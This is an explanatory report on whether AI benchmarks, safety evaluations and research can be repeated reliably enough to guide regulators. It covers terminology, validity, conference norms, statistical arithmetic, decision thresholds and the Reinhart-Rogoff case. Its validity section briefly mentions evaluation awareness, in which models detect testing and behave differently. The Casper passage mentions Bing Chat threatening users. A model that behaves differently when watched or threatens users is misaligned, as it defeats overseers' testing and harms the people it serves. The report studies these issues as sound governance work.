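# Reproducibility in technical AI governance: whether AI research, benchmarks and audits can support policy

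## What it means to repeat an AI result, and why regulators need to know

Technical AI governance is the part of AI governance that requires engineering, mathematics or computer science. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) defines it as "technical analysis and tools for supporting the effective governance of AI". Governance here covers the processes and institutions through which people make, carry out and enforce decisions about AI. Unlike AI safety research, which tries to make AI systems themselves safer, technical AI governance aims to help the people who govern those systems. Technical work can alert them that a new capability, such as realistic fake video, calls for a response. It can also help them compare possible rules and enforce the one they choose.

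Regulators get evidence about what AI systems do mainly from benchmarks, safety evaluations and audits. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks or prompts with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. A safety evaluation tests whether a model has a dangerous ability or tendency, or whether its safeguards hold. Developers run these tests on their own frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the time. In an audit, someone other than the team that built an AI system examines the system or its developer against stated criteria.

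Governments already rely on this evidence. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them. But the methods lag behind, and Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues call testing some kinds of system "more an art than a science". Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, surveyed policy documents from the EU, the US and China and found significant gaps between what the policies require and what current technical tools can do.

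Regulators rarely watch a test. They receive a number and have to decide how far to trust it. One way to check it is to repeat the test, which can be done in several ways.

### Rerun, reproduction, replication

Suppose a developer claims that its model refuses 94% of harmful prompts. The claim is based on a benchmark of 500 requests for help with crimes, weapons and similar topics, of which the model refused 470 and answered 30. A scorer, the part of a benchmark that turns each reply into a score, decided which replies counted as refusals. The scorer in this example is a second language model that follows a written rubric.

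The developer can first rerun the test to check repeatability, which means that the same team gets the same result with the same setup. The team needs the same checkpoint (a saved version of the model), 500 prompts, settings and scorer. The result may still change because language models usually pick their words partly at random, so a model that refused a prompt the first time can answer it the second. If reruns give 93%, 94% and 95%, this noise is small, but if they range from 85% to 98%, the developer should not have published a single figure.

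Machine learning results can vary widely between runs. Desai, Abdelhamid and Padalkar (2024), in *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?*, cite an experiment in which one small neural network was trained sixteen times. The runs differed only in their random seeds, the numbers that determine the chance elements of training, yet the resulting models had accuracies from 8.6% to 99.0%. A finished model would probably vary much less from test to test. Rerunning a test reveals little besides random variation, since a bug in the scorer, for example, would be present in every rerun.

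A reproduction requires a different team to get the same result with the original data, code and setup. To check the result, the team needs the developer's artefacts, meaning the prompts, the code, the scorer's rubric, the logs and the exact model version. If one is missing, the attempt may fail for reasons unrelated to the claim, for example because the developer has since updated the model under the same product name. With all of them, the team can check whether the test as described yields 470 refusals. It may also learn from the logs that the developer ran the test ten times and published the best run.

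Desai and colleagues argue that an outsider who only reruns a study's code adds almost nothing to the original result, and that the value lies in checking the implementation. One of their examples is a 2017 study that reported 91% accuracy in identifying suicidal thoughts from brain scans. The research team had shared its code and some of its data. Other researchers examined the method and found that information from the test data had leaked into the design of the classifier, which inflated the figure. Rerunning the code would not have revealed the leak. The study was ultimately retracted.

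In a replication, a different team reaches the same finding with its own materials or a changed setup. For the 94% claim, the team would write its own harmful prompts, build its own scorer and use them to test the model. It would need access to the model and the developer's clear definitions of "harmful" and "refuses", but not the developer's prompts, which the developer may have good reason to keep secret. If the team gets a similar figure, the result probably reflects the model and not the particular list of 500 requests.

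A replication can't be expected to match the original result exactly. If each team draws its 500 prompts at random from the same large pool, the standard error of the 94% figure is √(0.94 × 0.06 ÷ 500), or about 1.1 percentage points, so two careful teams could differ by three points through chance alone. In *Artifact Review and Badging* (2020), the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that awards badges to papers with checkable materials, asked only that results agree within a tolerance suited to the type of experiment and that any differences not change the main claims.

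If a replication came out at 71%, the number alone would not explain why it differed from the original figure. The new prompts might be harder, the new scorer might be stricter, or the original figure might be wrong. To find out which, someone will usually have to attempt a reproduction as well.

Replication can catch faults that a rerun would miss. Desai and colleagues describe deep learning models that detected pneumonia very well in test images from the hospital systems that supplied the training data, but significantly worse in images from elsewhere. The models had picked up on features of the hospitals, and could identify the source hospital with over 99.9% accuracy. Edward Raff, in The Gradient's *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning* (2020), gives a reason to replicate without the original code, which is that it may contain bugs that make the result look better than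 it is. If nobody can obtain the result without that code, the paper may not explain what made the method work.

### The same words with opposite meanings

Raff calls this kind of check "independent reproducibility" and uses "replication" for running the authors' own code. Many others use the words this way. Desai and colleagues cite a review that counted 34 definitions and interpretations of these terms, and a survey at a parallel computing conference in which only 32% of respondents said they could tell repeatability, reproducibility and replicability apart. They also cite Lorena Barba, who sorts the literature into three groups. The first makes no distinction between the terms. The second, B1, uses "reproducibility" for work with the original data and code and "replicability" for work with new data. The third, B2, reverses these meanings.

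Until May 2020, ACM's "Results Replicated" badge meant that another team had used the original team's artefacts, and "Results Reproduced" meant that it had done without them. *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) swapped the two definitions, on the advice of a standards body, to bring computing into line with other sciences. Readers therefore need to check an ACM badge's version number. The US National Academies make the same distinction as ACM now does, according to *Repeatability, Reproducibility, Replicability, Reusability (4R) in Journals' Policies and Software/Data Management* (2023), and so does the survey *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (2024).

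In *Reproducibility*, a paper for a workshop on technical AI governance at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025) argue that weak research standards leave policymakers unable to tell sound findings from noise. They use the terms the other way round, following the B2 convention as Desai and colleagues describe it. For them, "reproducibility" is the harder test, in which another team changes the method or the data. Desai and colleagues do not follow B2 themselves; their scheme is close to ACM's, except that they count rebuilding an experiment from its published description as reproducibility.

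| What the second team does | ACM since May 2020 | ACM before | Desai and colleagues | Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the original code on the original data | reproduced | replicated | reproducibility | replicability (under the convention they cite) |
| Rebuilds the same experiment with its own materials | replicated | reproduced | reproducibility | replicability |
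| Deliberately changes the method or the data | replicated | reproduced | replicability | reproducibility |

These different definitions could easily confuse a regulator. Suppose a rule required "reproducible" evidence for the 94% claim. Under ACM's current definition, the developer would have to give others its prompts and scorer so they could obtain the figure again. Under the workshop paper's definition, the finding would have to hold up in a different test, which is a much stronger demand.

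The rest of this report follows ACM's current usage. A reproduction uses the original data, code and setup, and a replication uses new materials or a changed setup. When the distinction does not matter, the report uses "reproducibility" as the general term for whether a result holds up when others repeat the work.

### A repeatable result can still be wrong

The claim may still mislead even if the developer's reruns all give 94% and an outside team reproduces that figure exactly. Repeating a result doesn't establish validity, which is whether a test measures what people take it to measure. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues distinguish several ways an evaluation can fall short on validity.

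An evaluation has internal validity if its result reflects the model and not the testing method. A scorer might, for example, count every reply that opens with an apology as a refusal, even if the reply then gives full instructions. If this produces a refusal rate of 94%, anyone who repeats the test with that scorer will get the same wrong figure.

Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures the concept it is meant to measure. The developer counted refusals, while a regulator presumably cares whether the model is hard to misuse. If the 500 prompts were blunt and obvious, a high score is little evidence that the model would resist a patient criminal. A model that refused every request, including harmless ones, would also score 100%.

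An evaluation has ecological validity if its results carry over to conditions outside the test. Real users spread a request over several messages or write in other languages, and Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues note that language models' safety varies considerably between languages. Some models may also detect that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently.

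Safety evaluations have a further limit. The 30 harmful answers prove that the model will sometimes help. A tester with better elicitation (the prompting, tools and effort that bring out what a model can do) might have got more, so the 470 refusals do not prove that the model would never help on those topics. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues conclude that such tests give only a lower bound on a model's potential for harmful behaviour. Replication with new prompts, languages and scorers can uncover several of these faults, but it will miss any that both teams share, such as the assumption that refusals are the right thing to count.

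### What machine learning researchers ask of one another

Machine learning researchers have developed their own norms for checkable work, largely through conferences. NeurIPS, the leading conference, tried out a reproducibility checklist on the final versions of its 2018 papers and made it compulsory for all submissions in 2019. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) describes the programme. Authors answered "yes", "no" or "not applicable" to items such as a link to the source code, an account of how they collected and divided the data, the exact number of evaluation runs, a definition of the measure they reported, error bars, and the computers they used. Applying the checklist to the 94% claim would bring out details a regulator would want, including how many times the developer ran the test, what it counted as a refusal and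 how large the margin of error was.

But authors fill in the checklist themselves, and Pineau and colleagues say it is an open question whether the answers are accurate. In 2019, authors said they had clearly defined their measures in 87% of submissions, but marked error bars as not applicable in 36%. The organisers found this combination surprising. About a third of reviewers said the answers had helped them. NeurIPS also began to expect code with accepted papers that presented experiments on a new algorithm, though it did not enforce this. The share of accepted papers with code rose from under half in 2018 to about three quarters. Pineau and colleagues acknowledged that they had no conclusive evidence that papers had improved.

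NeurIPS (2021) expanded its reproducibility checklist to cover research ethics and societal impact. NeurIPS now rejects any submission without the checklist, but authors may answer "no" to a question if they give a reason, and "the code is proprietary" is an acceptable reason. For closed models, which their developers do not release, NeurIPS asks that other researchers have "some path to reproducing or verifying the results".

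The reproducibility challenges rely on volunteers, who pick a published paper, test its claims and write up what they find. Many have done so as a course project. Joelle Pineau launched the first challenge in 2018. For the 2019 NeurIPS edition, volunteers signed up to test 173 papers, and 84 reports went to review. Volunteers' reports seldom give a simple pass or fail, and the organisers write in NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* that reproducibility is "not a binary outcome". In 2026 the challenge became an official track of NeurIPS.

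ACM offers badges to authors who submit their artefacts for review. One badge certifies that the materials are in a public archive, another that reviewers could run them, and a third that a different team has obtained the main results. Only the third means the claim has been tested again. Taking part is optional, and the 2020 rules let authors leave out proprietary materials if they documented the omission.

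These norms suit ordinary research papers, which usually claim that a new method beats an old one and whose errors mostly affect other researchers. They are poorly suited to a claim that a model is safe to release. They apply only to people who submit papers, and a developer can announce its 94% result on the day of release without submitting anything. Even if it did submit a paper, it could withhold the prompts and the scorer, explain why, and still satisfy the checklist. The item on risky releases covers whether authors have safeguards in place, but does not require that anyone else be able to test them. NeurIPS (2026) presents the checklist as an aid to authors' reflection, which is reasonable for a conference but makes it a weak basis for granting a licence.

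Reproduction can also come too late for regulators. Volunteers in a reproducibility challenge start once a paper is out, and NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* accepts studies of work published as far back as 2025. Researchers can wait that long, but a regulator often has to act on a result much sooner. It may need to classify a model, for example as powerful enough to carry extra duties, and a few points of noise can change the outcome if the score is close to the threshold. It may need to decide whether to allow or restrict a release when perhaps only the developer has run the safety evaluations. It may also need to judge whether a developer has complied with a rule. Because the developer may dispute that judgment, the regulator needs a finding that a second examiner could also reach.

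## The argument that weak replication weakens AI policy, and the argument against waiting for it

Regulators who cannot repeat a test themselves have to rely on published research, and Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams argue that AI research is not reliable enough for that. They want researchers to preregister their experiments, use larger samples and publish negative results, and they want governments to insist on these practices. Other researchers also distrust industry's influence on the evidence, but they conclude that AI companies benefit when governments wait for better evidence before they regulate.

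### From fast publication to weak policy

The Mason-Williams argument starts with the volume of research. Using the publications database Dimensions, they found that yearly output in information and computer science rose 72%, from about 476,000 publications in 2019 to 819,000 in 2024. Growth in the six other fields they examined ranged from 12% in the physical sciences to 34% in economics. They argue that standards are too weak for a field growing this fast. AI conferences do not require preregistration, many offer no guidance on sample sizes, and researchers seldom publish negative results.

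They infer that AI research has a low "signal-to-noise ratio", meaning that too few papers have reproducible findings (in their stricter sense of the word) relative to those with irreproducible ones. Policymakers reading this literature can't tell which risks are real, and experts who disagree about the risks can each find papers to support them. Companies know far more about their own systems than regulators do, and when the public evidence is this muddled, few people can contradict them with confidence. The authors fear regulatory capture, in which an industry bends the rules meant to restrain it. Policymakers who don't understand the risks also fail to demand better research, which perpetuates the problem.

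They cite economics, cancer biology and psychology as a warning, since other teams tried and failed to replicate prominent findings in those fields. They do not say that governments should wait for AI research to improve before regulating AI.

### What their figures can support

The authors call their figures "entirely indicative". They use all of computer science as a proxy for AI because AI is one of its most active areas, so the 72% also counts papers on subjects such as databases and networks. AI research may have grown faster or slower than that.

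They measure replicability by counting the NeurIPS papers that mention GitHub, a website where programmers share code. A paper can mention GitHub without sharing its own code, and a purely theoretical paper may have no code to share, as they acknowledge. Shared code also helps much more with reproduction than with replication. The count rose over the period, which is at least a sign of improvement.

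They also chart the seven fields by publication speed and reproducibility, scoring reproducibility largely by judgment. They gave psychology and economics moderate scores because those fields had adopted preregistration, so the chart can't serve as evidence that preregistration works.

Part of the case for giving computer science a low score is that language models replicated only 24% of a set of leading papers from a 2024 conference. The figure comes from PaperBench. *NatureBench* (2026), a paper on a later test of coding agents, describes PaperBench as a benchmark in which AI agents must reconstruct conference papers from scratch. A low replication rate could mean that the papers were unclear or that the agents were weak, since better agents would score higher on the same papers.

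None of this makes AI research reliable. But the ratio at the centre of the argument is one the authors never measured.

### Why more papers need not mean less reliable papers

Growth by itself would not lower the ratio. A formula from medical statistics makes this easy to see. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, calculated the share of positive findings that are true. A positive finding here is a claim that some effect exists, backed by a statistically significant result. The share depends on three quantities:

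- R, the number of true hypotheses that researchers test for each false one
- power, the chance that a study detects an effect that is really there
- α, the chance that a study reports an effect that is not there, usually 5%

In the absence of bias, the share is

(power × R) ÷ (power × R + α)

Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 200 are true and 800 false, so that R is 0.25. With a power of 0.8, they detect 160 of the true effects. They also get 40 false positives, which is 5% of 800, so 160 of their 200 positive findings, or 80%, are true. With a power of 0.3, they detect only 60 true effects and still get 40 false positives, so the share drops to 60%.

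If the field then grows by 72% with no change in quality, researchers test 1,720 hypotheses and report about 344 positive findings, of which 275 (still 80%) are true.

Growth would lower the share if it also brought in newcomers who tested less plausible ideas, rushed and ran smaller studies, or reported results selectively. Ioannidis adds a term for biases like selective reporting, defined as the proportion of results that should have been negative but that researchers present as positive. The share can also fall when many teams test the same hypothesis. If ten teams independently test a false one, there is a 40% chance that at least one of them gets a false positive, and that team's paper may be the only one anybody notices.

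| Situation | Share of positive findings that are true |
|---|---|
| One true hypothesis per four false, power 0.8 | 80% |
| The same, with 72% more studies | 80% |
| Power falls to 0.3 | 60% |
| Only one true hypothesis per nine false, power 0.8 | 64% |
| Researchers present a tenth of would-be negative results as positive, power 0.8 | 59% |
| Ten teams test each question and readers notice only whether anyone succeeded, power 0.8 | 38% |

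Ioannidis concluded that findings are less likely to be true in "hotter" fields, where many teams compete. In 2005, he used AI methods as an example of an area where techniques were still experimental and researchers reported only their best results. He also allowed that a popular field may attract larger studies and better standards. The link between rapid growth and unreliable findings is therefore plausible for AI, where many teams chase the same benchmarks, but Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams do not supply the evidence needed to support it.

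A weaker version of their first premise does hold. In the example, growth of 72% raises the number of false findings from 40 to 69, even though the share stays the same. If the number of people checking results doesn't rise as well, more errors will go uncorrected, and a regulator will encounter more of them.

Goodman and Greenland (2007) agreed with Ioannidis that false claims are more common than many people suspect, but called his proof that most findings are false partly circular, because his model allowed even good studies to provide only modest evidence. Ioannidis (2007) replied that his equations work with any significance level and that the probability of a finding being true ranged from 0.1% to 85% in his own examples. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* points out that the model also treats every hypothesis as either true or false. Many questions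 about AI are matters of degree, such as how much a model helps a novice hacker, and many machine learning papers report no significance test. The percentages above therefore don't estimate how much AI research is true, but they are useful for working out how changes, including the three Mason-Williams remedies, would affect the reliability of findings.

### What the three remedies would do

Preregistration is meant to reduce bias. Researchers who have seen their data can easily think of a hypothesis that fits, and may come to believe they expected the result. If they have publicly recorded their hypothesis and analysis plan beforehand, reviewers can tell a prediction from an explanation made up afterwards. For a benchmark, the plan could fix the prompts, the settings and the number of runs, so that a team couldn't try a dozen prompt formats and report only the best one. In the table, removing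 the bias raises the share from 59% to 80%. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams cite a survey in which researchers said preregistration added stress and made projects longer, but recommended it anyway. Conferences and reviewers would have to agree to a mandate.

Larger samples raise statistical power, and going from a power of 0.3 to 0.8 raises the share of findings that are true from 60% to 80%. Psychologists and doctors have to recruit volunteers to get larger samples, while most AI experiments need only more computing time. The paper proposes that conferences set expectations for sample sizes and statistical reporting, and that public computing centres such as the EU's AI Factories give researchers the capacity to run bigger experiments. Larger samples reduce only random error, though, and don't correct for a faulty scorer.

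Publishing negative results addresses crowding, where many teams test the same question. If ten teams test one question and a reader knows only that at least one succeeded, the reader should put the chance that the effect is real at 38%. If all ten published and nine had found nothing, the reader could safely dismiss the effect, because ten studies with a power of 0.8 would almost never produce only one success if the effect were real. But journals tend to reject negative results and other researchers rarely cite them, so few people write them up. The authors want more funding for workshops that welcome negative results, and they praise a NeurIPS workshop that ran a "debunking challenge" in 2024.

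The authors admit that their proposals would slow research, burden researchers and use more computing power. They also suggest applying the standards at least to research that policymakers use. This narrower version seems much easier to defend, since most AI papers never reach a regulator.

Going by the arithmetic, testing findings a second time seems to offer the largest gain, but none of the three remedies requires it.

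### What one replication is worth

Suppose that of 100 positive findings from the field with low-powered studies, 60 are true and 40 are false. Independent teams try to replicate all of them, with a power of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 5%. They succeed with 48 of the true findings and 2 of the false ones, so a finding that replicates has a 96% chance of being true (48 of 50). Of the 50 that fail to replicate, 12 are true, so a failed finding still has a 24% chance of being true.

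*The Clinical Interpretation of Research* (Pauker, 2005) gives a shortcut for such calculations. Odds of 60 to 40 equal 1.5. A success multiplies the odds by power divided by α, here 0.8 ÷ 0.05 = 16. The new odds are 24 to 1, or a probability of 96%. A failure multiplies the original odds by 0.2 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.21.

Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way*, extended Ioannidis's model to cover repeated successes. In their example, ten teams study the same question, each with a power of 0.8, in a field with one true hypothesis for every ten false ones. If all a reader knows is that at least one team found an effect, the effect has about a 20% chance of being real. If at least three teams found it, the chance is 90%.

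They attached the conditions that replications have adequate power and that researchers report them whatever the outcome. With a power of only 0.3, a failed replication would lower the probability in the example above from 60% to 53%, which is hardly worth the effort. A second team could also repeat the first team's mistake, for instance by using the same faulty scorer. If half of all false findings replicated for this reason, a successful replication would raise the probability from 60% to just 71%. Only a well-powered, independent replication would raise it to 96%, and for many claims about commercial AI models, that would require access that the developer alone can grant.

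### Whether companies gain from poor evidence

The last step in the Mason-Williams argument is that companies gain influence when public evidence is poor. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested a similar claim in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*. They collected 2,664 public comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI from US federal agencies, and used language models to extract the sources each comment cited.

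Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone let companies capture regulators through information. If companies were overwhelming regulators with technical studies, their comments should have contained many citations, but they contained relatively few. At equal length, comments from universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations had 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses, and universities cited research articles about eight times as often.

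This weakens the argument, but only to a limited extent. Companies can also lobby, talk to the press and testify to Congress, as Tran and colleagues point out. Citations in a public comment also don't show what a company knows but keeps private, which is the advantage that matters most here. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists this imbalance among the main obstacles for policymakers: much of what developers know about their products is proprietary, and for commercial reasons they are reluctant to share their risk assessments.

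The same study partly supports the worry about noise. About 42% of the research citations in the comments were to preprints that had not yet been peer reviewed when the commenter cited them. This share did not differ reliably between types of commenter once the researchers allowed for comment length and differences between individual organisations. Of the 921 distinct preprints, 44% later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue. Peer review does not guarantee that a finding will replicate, and some good work never goes through it, but regulators are still receiving a lot of very early research from all types of commenter.

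### The case against waiting

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, are at least as suspicious of industry as Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams. They also value evidence, but they object to a standard so high that governments can't act until someone meets it.

They argue that the evidence on AI is a skewed sample of the risks. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what went wrong. Some harms are also much harder to measure than others. Researchers can easily catch a model making openly bigoted statements, for example, but its subtler associations about different groups tend to survive training. And there is no data on a disaster that has never happened. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before the one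 that destroyed it. A government that acts only on strong evidence will therefore neglect risks that are new, hard to study or embarrassing to the companies concerned.

Tobacco and fossil fuel companies spent decades calling for more research to delay regulation. Casper and colleagues see similarities in the debate over SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of advanced models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024, saying that regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science". The parallel is suggestive but not conclusive, because people also ask for more evidence when the evidence is thin, as it was for catastrophic harm from AI in 2024.

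Casper and colleagues' more useful contribution is a distinction between substantive and process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, for example by banning a use. Process regulation governs how they do it, for example by making them register large models, assess risks or report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that scientific uncertainty can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing information. They list 15 process measures, including independent risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, in February 2025 none of the seven jurisdictions they examined fully required developers to obtain independent risk assessments.

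They expect two objections. The first is that the measures would burden developers. They answer that process rules usually cost less than substantive ones and that leading companies have already promised to do some of this. The second is that process rules would lead to stricter ones. They reply that this would happen only if the new information persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence is supposed to work. The second answer is better than the first, because they never estimate the costs and some process rules can be a heavy burden. For instance, if a developer must complete an independent assessment before release, the rule delays the product just as a temporary ban would.

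One of Casper and colleagues' main targets is a 2024 statement by seventeen academics, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. In it, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard". Casper and colleagues complain that the statement's milestones are too vague to act on, and that it left out the industry ties of five of its authors. But the statement applied its high standard only to highly committal policy, and it also called for more transparency, monitoring of AI after release and possibly a registry of capable models. Casper and colleagues want much the same measures, but they want governments to require them now, while the statement mostly recommends studying how to require them.

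Rishi Bommasani and a larger group of authors returned to the subject in *Science* in July 2025 and moved some way towards their critics. They cited Casper and colleagues, repeated the warning about tobacco and fossil fuels, and listed their outside roles. They no longer mentioned a high evidentiary standard, and argued instead that policy should speed up the production of evidence. They said governments should encourage testing before release, require companies to disclose more about their safety practices, monitor harms after release, and legally protect outside researchers, whom companies' terms of service can deter from probing a model's safeguards. Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy*, an interview about the article, adds that policymakers can help experts who disagree find some common ground.

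Both camps now favour rules that generate evidence. They still disagree about how much evidence a government needs before it restricts something, and neither offers a way to work that out.

### When a replication is worth waiting for

Djulbegovic and Hozo (2007), in *When Should Potentially False Research Findings Be Considered Acceptable?*, used decision theory to work out how probable it must be that a medical finding is true before doctors should act on it. If B is the net benefit of acting on a true finding and H is the net harm of acting on a false one, it makes sense to act when the probability that the finding is true exceeds 1 ÷ (1 + B/H).

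Suppose a study finds that an AI system causes some harm. Acting costs 10, in any unit, and prevents the harm completely. If the harm is real and nobody acts, it costs 100. Acting on a true finding saves 90 and acting on a false one wastes 10, so B/H is 9 and the threshold is 10%. A regulator should act on any finding that is more than 10% likely to be true, far below what scientists would accept as proof.

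If the finding is 60% likely to be true, the regulator should act whether or not it replicates. A successful replication would raise the probability to 96%, and a failed one would lower it to about 24%, which is still above the threshold for acting. The regulator therefore gains nothing by waiting, and if a tenth of the harm would occur in the meantime, waiting adds 6 to the expected harm.

At a probability of 8%, the regulator shouldn't act on the original study alone, but a successful replication would raise the probability to about 58% and justify acting. The replication has only an 11% chance of success, since most findings this doubtful will fail, but it is still worth having. Doing nothing has an expected cost of 8, while replicating first and acting only if the replication succeeds has an expected cost of 2.7. The regulator should therefore be willing to spend up to 5.3 on the replication,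 or about 2 if half of the harm would occur before the result came in.

With these costs, a single replication of this quality can change the decision only if the finding is initially between about 0.7% and 35% likely to be true. The range shifts with the cost of acting, which is why Casper and colleagues' distinction matters. For a ban that costs 50, the threshold is 50%, and a replication could change the decision for any finding between about 6% and 83%. The study with a 60% chance of being right would justify the less costly measure at once, but a regulator considering the ban has good reason to wait for a replication. For a registration rule that costs 1, the threshold is 1%, and a failed replication could overturn the decision only for findings that were initially less than about 5% likely to be true.

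A regulator can often avoid choosing between acting on unreplicated research and waiting for replication. It can impose a light rule immediately and commission a replication before it considers a more burdensome one. This works best when the light rule is easy to repeal and gives the replication team the access it needs.

The same reasoning applies to reassuring results, which people may be less inclined to check. Suppose a developer's tests make it 95% likely that a model is safe. The 5% chance of harm is below the 10% threshold, so the regulator would allow the release. If an independent team then failed to replicate the result, the probability of safety would fall to about 80%. The chance of harm would then be about 20%, and the regulator should step in. Under these assumptions, a developer's claim of safety deserves replication more than a well-supported warning does.

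Real regulators don't have these numbers. They have to guess the probabilities and argue about the losses, and Djulbegovic and Hozo warn that outside medicine both benefits and harms are very hard to quantify. But regulators can still do a rough version of the exercise by asking, before they request a replication, what they would do if it succeeded and what they would do if it failed. If they would do the same thing either way, they should not wait for the replication.

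Some replications also take more time and computing power than others, and a regulator need not start with the most demanding. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026), some of whose authors work at the EU's AI Office, notes that recent work on evidence-based policy leaves open how much testing a regulator may legally demand. EU law requires the burden of a measure to be proportionate to its purpose. The paper suggests starting with simple tests and moving to more demanding ones only if the results are unclear or worrying. To find out whether a model can discover and exploit software flaws, for example, a tester could first show it the faulty section of code. A model that clearly fails even then is unlikely to manage a real attack. If the model succeeds, the tester moves on to realistic tests that take more time and computing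 power. A regulator could order replications in the same way, beginning with a rerun of the developer's test on new prompts.

Whoever controls the model and the test materials can control how long a replication takes. If a regulator has promised to wait for the replication, a company that opposes the rule has a strong incentive to delay access. A regulator that decides to wait should therefore set a deadline and say in advance that it will act on the existing evidence if the company has not provided access by then.

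## Policies built on results that failed, and replication rules used against regulation

The case for stricter standards in AI research relies heavily on the history of other fields. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams argue that unreliable findings in economics, psychology and cancer biology led to bad policy, wasted effort and deaths. Their main example is a short economics paper from 2010 that politicians cited in favour of cutting public spending. The paper contained serious mistakes, but they changed its conclusions, and perhaps government policy, less than people usually claim.

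### The 90% threshold

By 2010, many governments had borrowed heavily to get through the financial crisis, and politicians disagreed about how soon to start cutting back. *Growth in a Time of Debt* (Reinhart and Rogoff, 2010) seemed to have found a limit to what a country could safely owe. Reinhart and Rogoff sorted each country's years from 1946 to 2009, for 20 advanced economies, into four groups by public debt as a share of GDP. In the three groups with debt below 90% of GDP, economies grew by an average of roughly 3% to 4% a year. In the group above 90%, they shrank by an average of 0.1% a year.

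Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013), in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?*, describe how policymakers used this result. Reinhart presented it to the budget committee of the US House of Representatives in 2011. The committee's chairman, Paul Ryan, called it "conclusive empirical evidence" in his 2013 budget plan, which the House passed. The plan cited no other source on how high debt affects growth. George Osborne, the British finance minister, and Olli Rehn, the European Commission's leading economic official, also cited the research often.

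For three years, outsiders could not work out how Reinhart and Rogoff had calculated their figure. They had posted their historical data online, which their journal did not require for papers of this kind, but had not specified which series and years they used or how they combined them. In a later addendum to *FAQ on Herndon, Ash and Pollin's Critique*, Rogoff (2013) confirms that the economist Dean Baker asked Reinhart for the paper's data in 2010 and got no reply, which Rogoff blames on the insulting tone of Baker's email. In April 2013, Reinhart and Rogoff sent their working spreadsheet to Herndon, Ash and Pollin, who published a critique eleven days later. Herndon, Ash and Pollin call their work a replication, but in ACM's current terms it was a reproduction.

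They found a formula that averaged rows 30 to 44 of the spreadsheet instead of rows 30 to 49. It left out the first five countries alphabetically: Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. Belgium mattered most, because its debt had been above 90% of GDP for 25 years, during which its economy grew by an average of 2.6% a year.

Reinhart and Rogoff had also left out several high-debt years just after the Second World War for Australia, Canada and New Zealand. New Zealand's economy grew by between 7.7% and 11.9% in three of its four missing years and shrank by 9.9% in the other.

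Finally, they had given every country in a group the same weight, however many years it had spent there. Britain's 19 years of high debt, with average growth of 2.4%, counted no more than New Zealand's one remaining year, 1951, when the economy shrank by 7.6% (miscopied as 7.9%). Only seven countries were left in the group, so that year made up a seventh of the average. Without New Zealand, average growth would have been 1.2%.

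Herndon and colleagues recalculated average growth for the high-debt group with each of these choices separately and in combination:

| Calculation | Average growth with debt above 90% of GDP |
|---|---|
| All available data, every year weighted equally | 2.2% |
| Formula error only | 1.9% |
| Missing years only | 1.9% |
| Equal weight for each country only | 1.9% |
| Formula error and missing years | 1.7% |
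| Formula error and equal country weights | 1.4% |
| Missing years and equal country weights | 0.3% |
| All three | 0.0% |
| All three and the copying slip | −0.1% |

The formula error made the paper notorious, but by itself it lowers the growth figure by only 0.3 points, as does each of the other two choices. The figure collapses only when the missing years and the country weights are combined, because together they give one bad year in New Zealand too much influence. A reviewer who tested the choices one at a time could have concluded that none of them mattered much.

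### What survived the corrections

In *Errata*, Reinhart and Rogoff (2013) accepted the formula error. Fixing it and a few blank cells raised average growth in the high-debt group to 0.3%. When they also restored missing years for New Zealand, the figure rose to 1.0% or 2.0%, depending on which of two historical series they used. They kept their own weighting throughout. Rogoff defends it as a normal way to stop one country's peculiarities from dominating the average, although here it had the opposite effect. Herndon and colleagues concede there could be an argument for the weighting, since 19 consecutive years in one country are not 19 independent pieces of evidence, but point out that Reinhart and Rogoff did not make it in the original paper.

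Rogoff also says he and Reinhart always preferred the median to the average, because extreme years distort it less. Their original median growth rate was 1.6% above the threshold and 2.9% in the group just below it, a gap of 1.3 points. In their corrected figures the gap is 0.4 or 1.0 points, again depending on which New Zealand series is used. Herndon and colleagues quote only the smaller gap. Their critique also needed corrections. Retraction Watch's *Influential Reinhart-Rogoff economics paper suffers spreadsheet error* (2013) reports that the critique had omitted Belgium from its list of the countries the spreadsheet left out.

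A longer paper that Reinhart and Rogoff published in 2012 with Vincent Reinhart put average growth at 2.3% when debt exceeded 90% of GDP, almost the same as the critics' 2.2%. Growth is somewhat slower in heavily indebted countries by both estimates. The critics put growth at 3.2% in the group just below the threshold, about one percentage point higher than above it, but there is no sudden drop at 90%.

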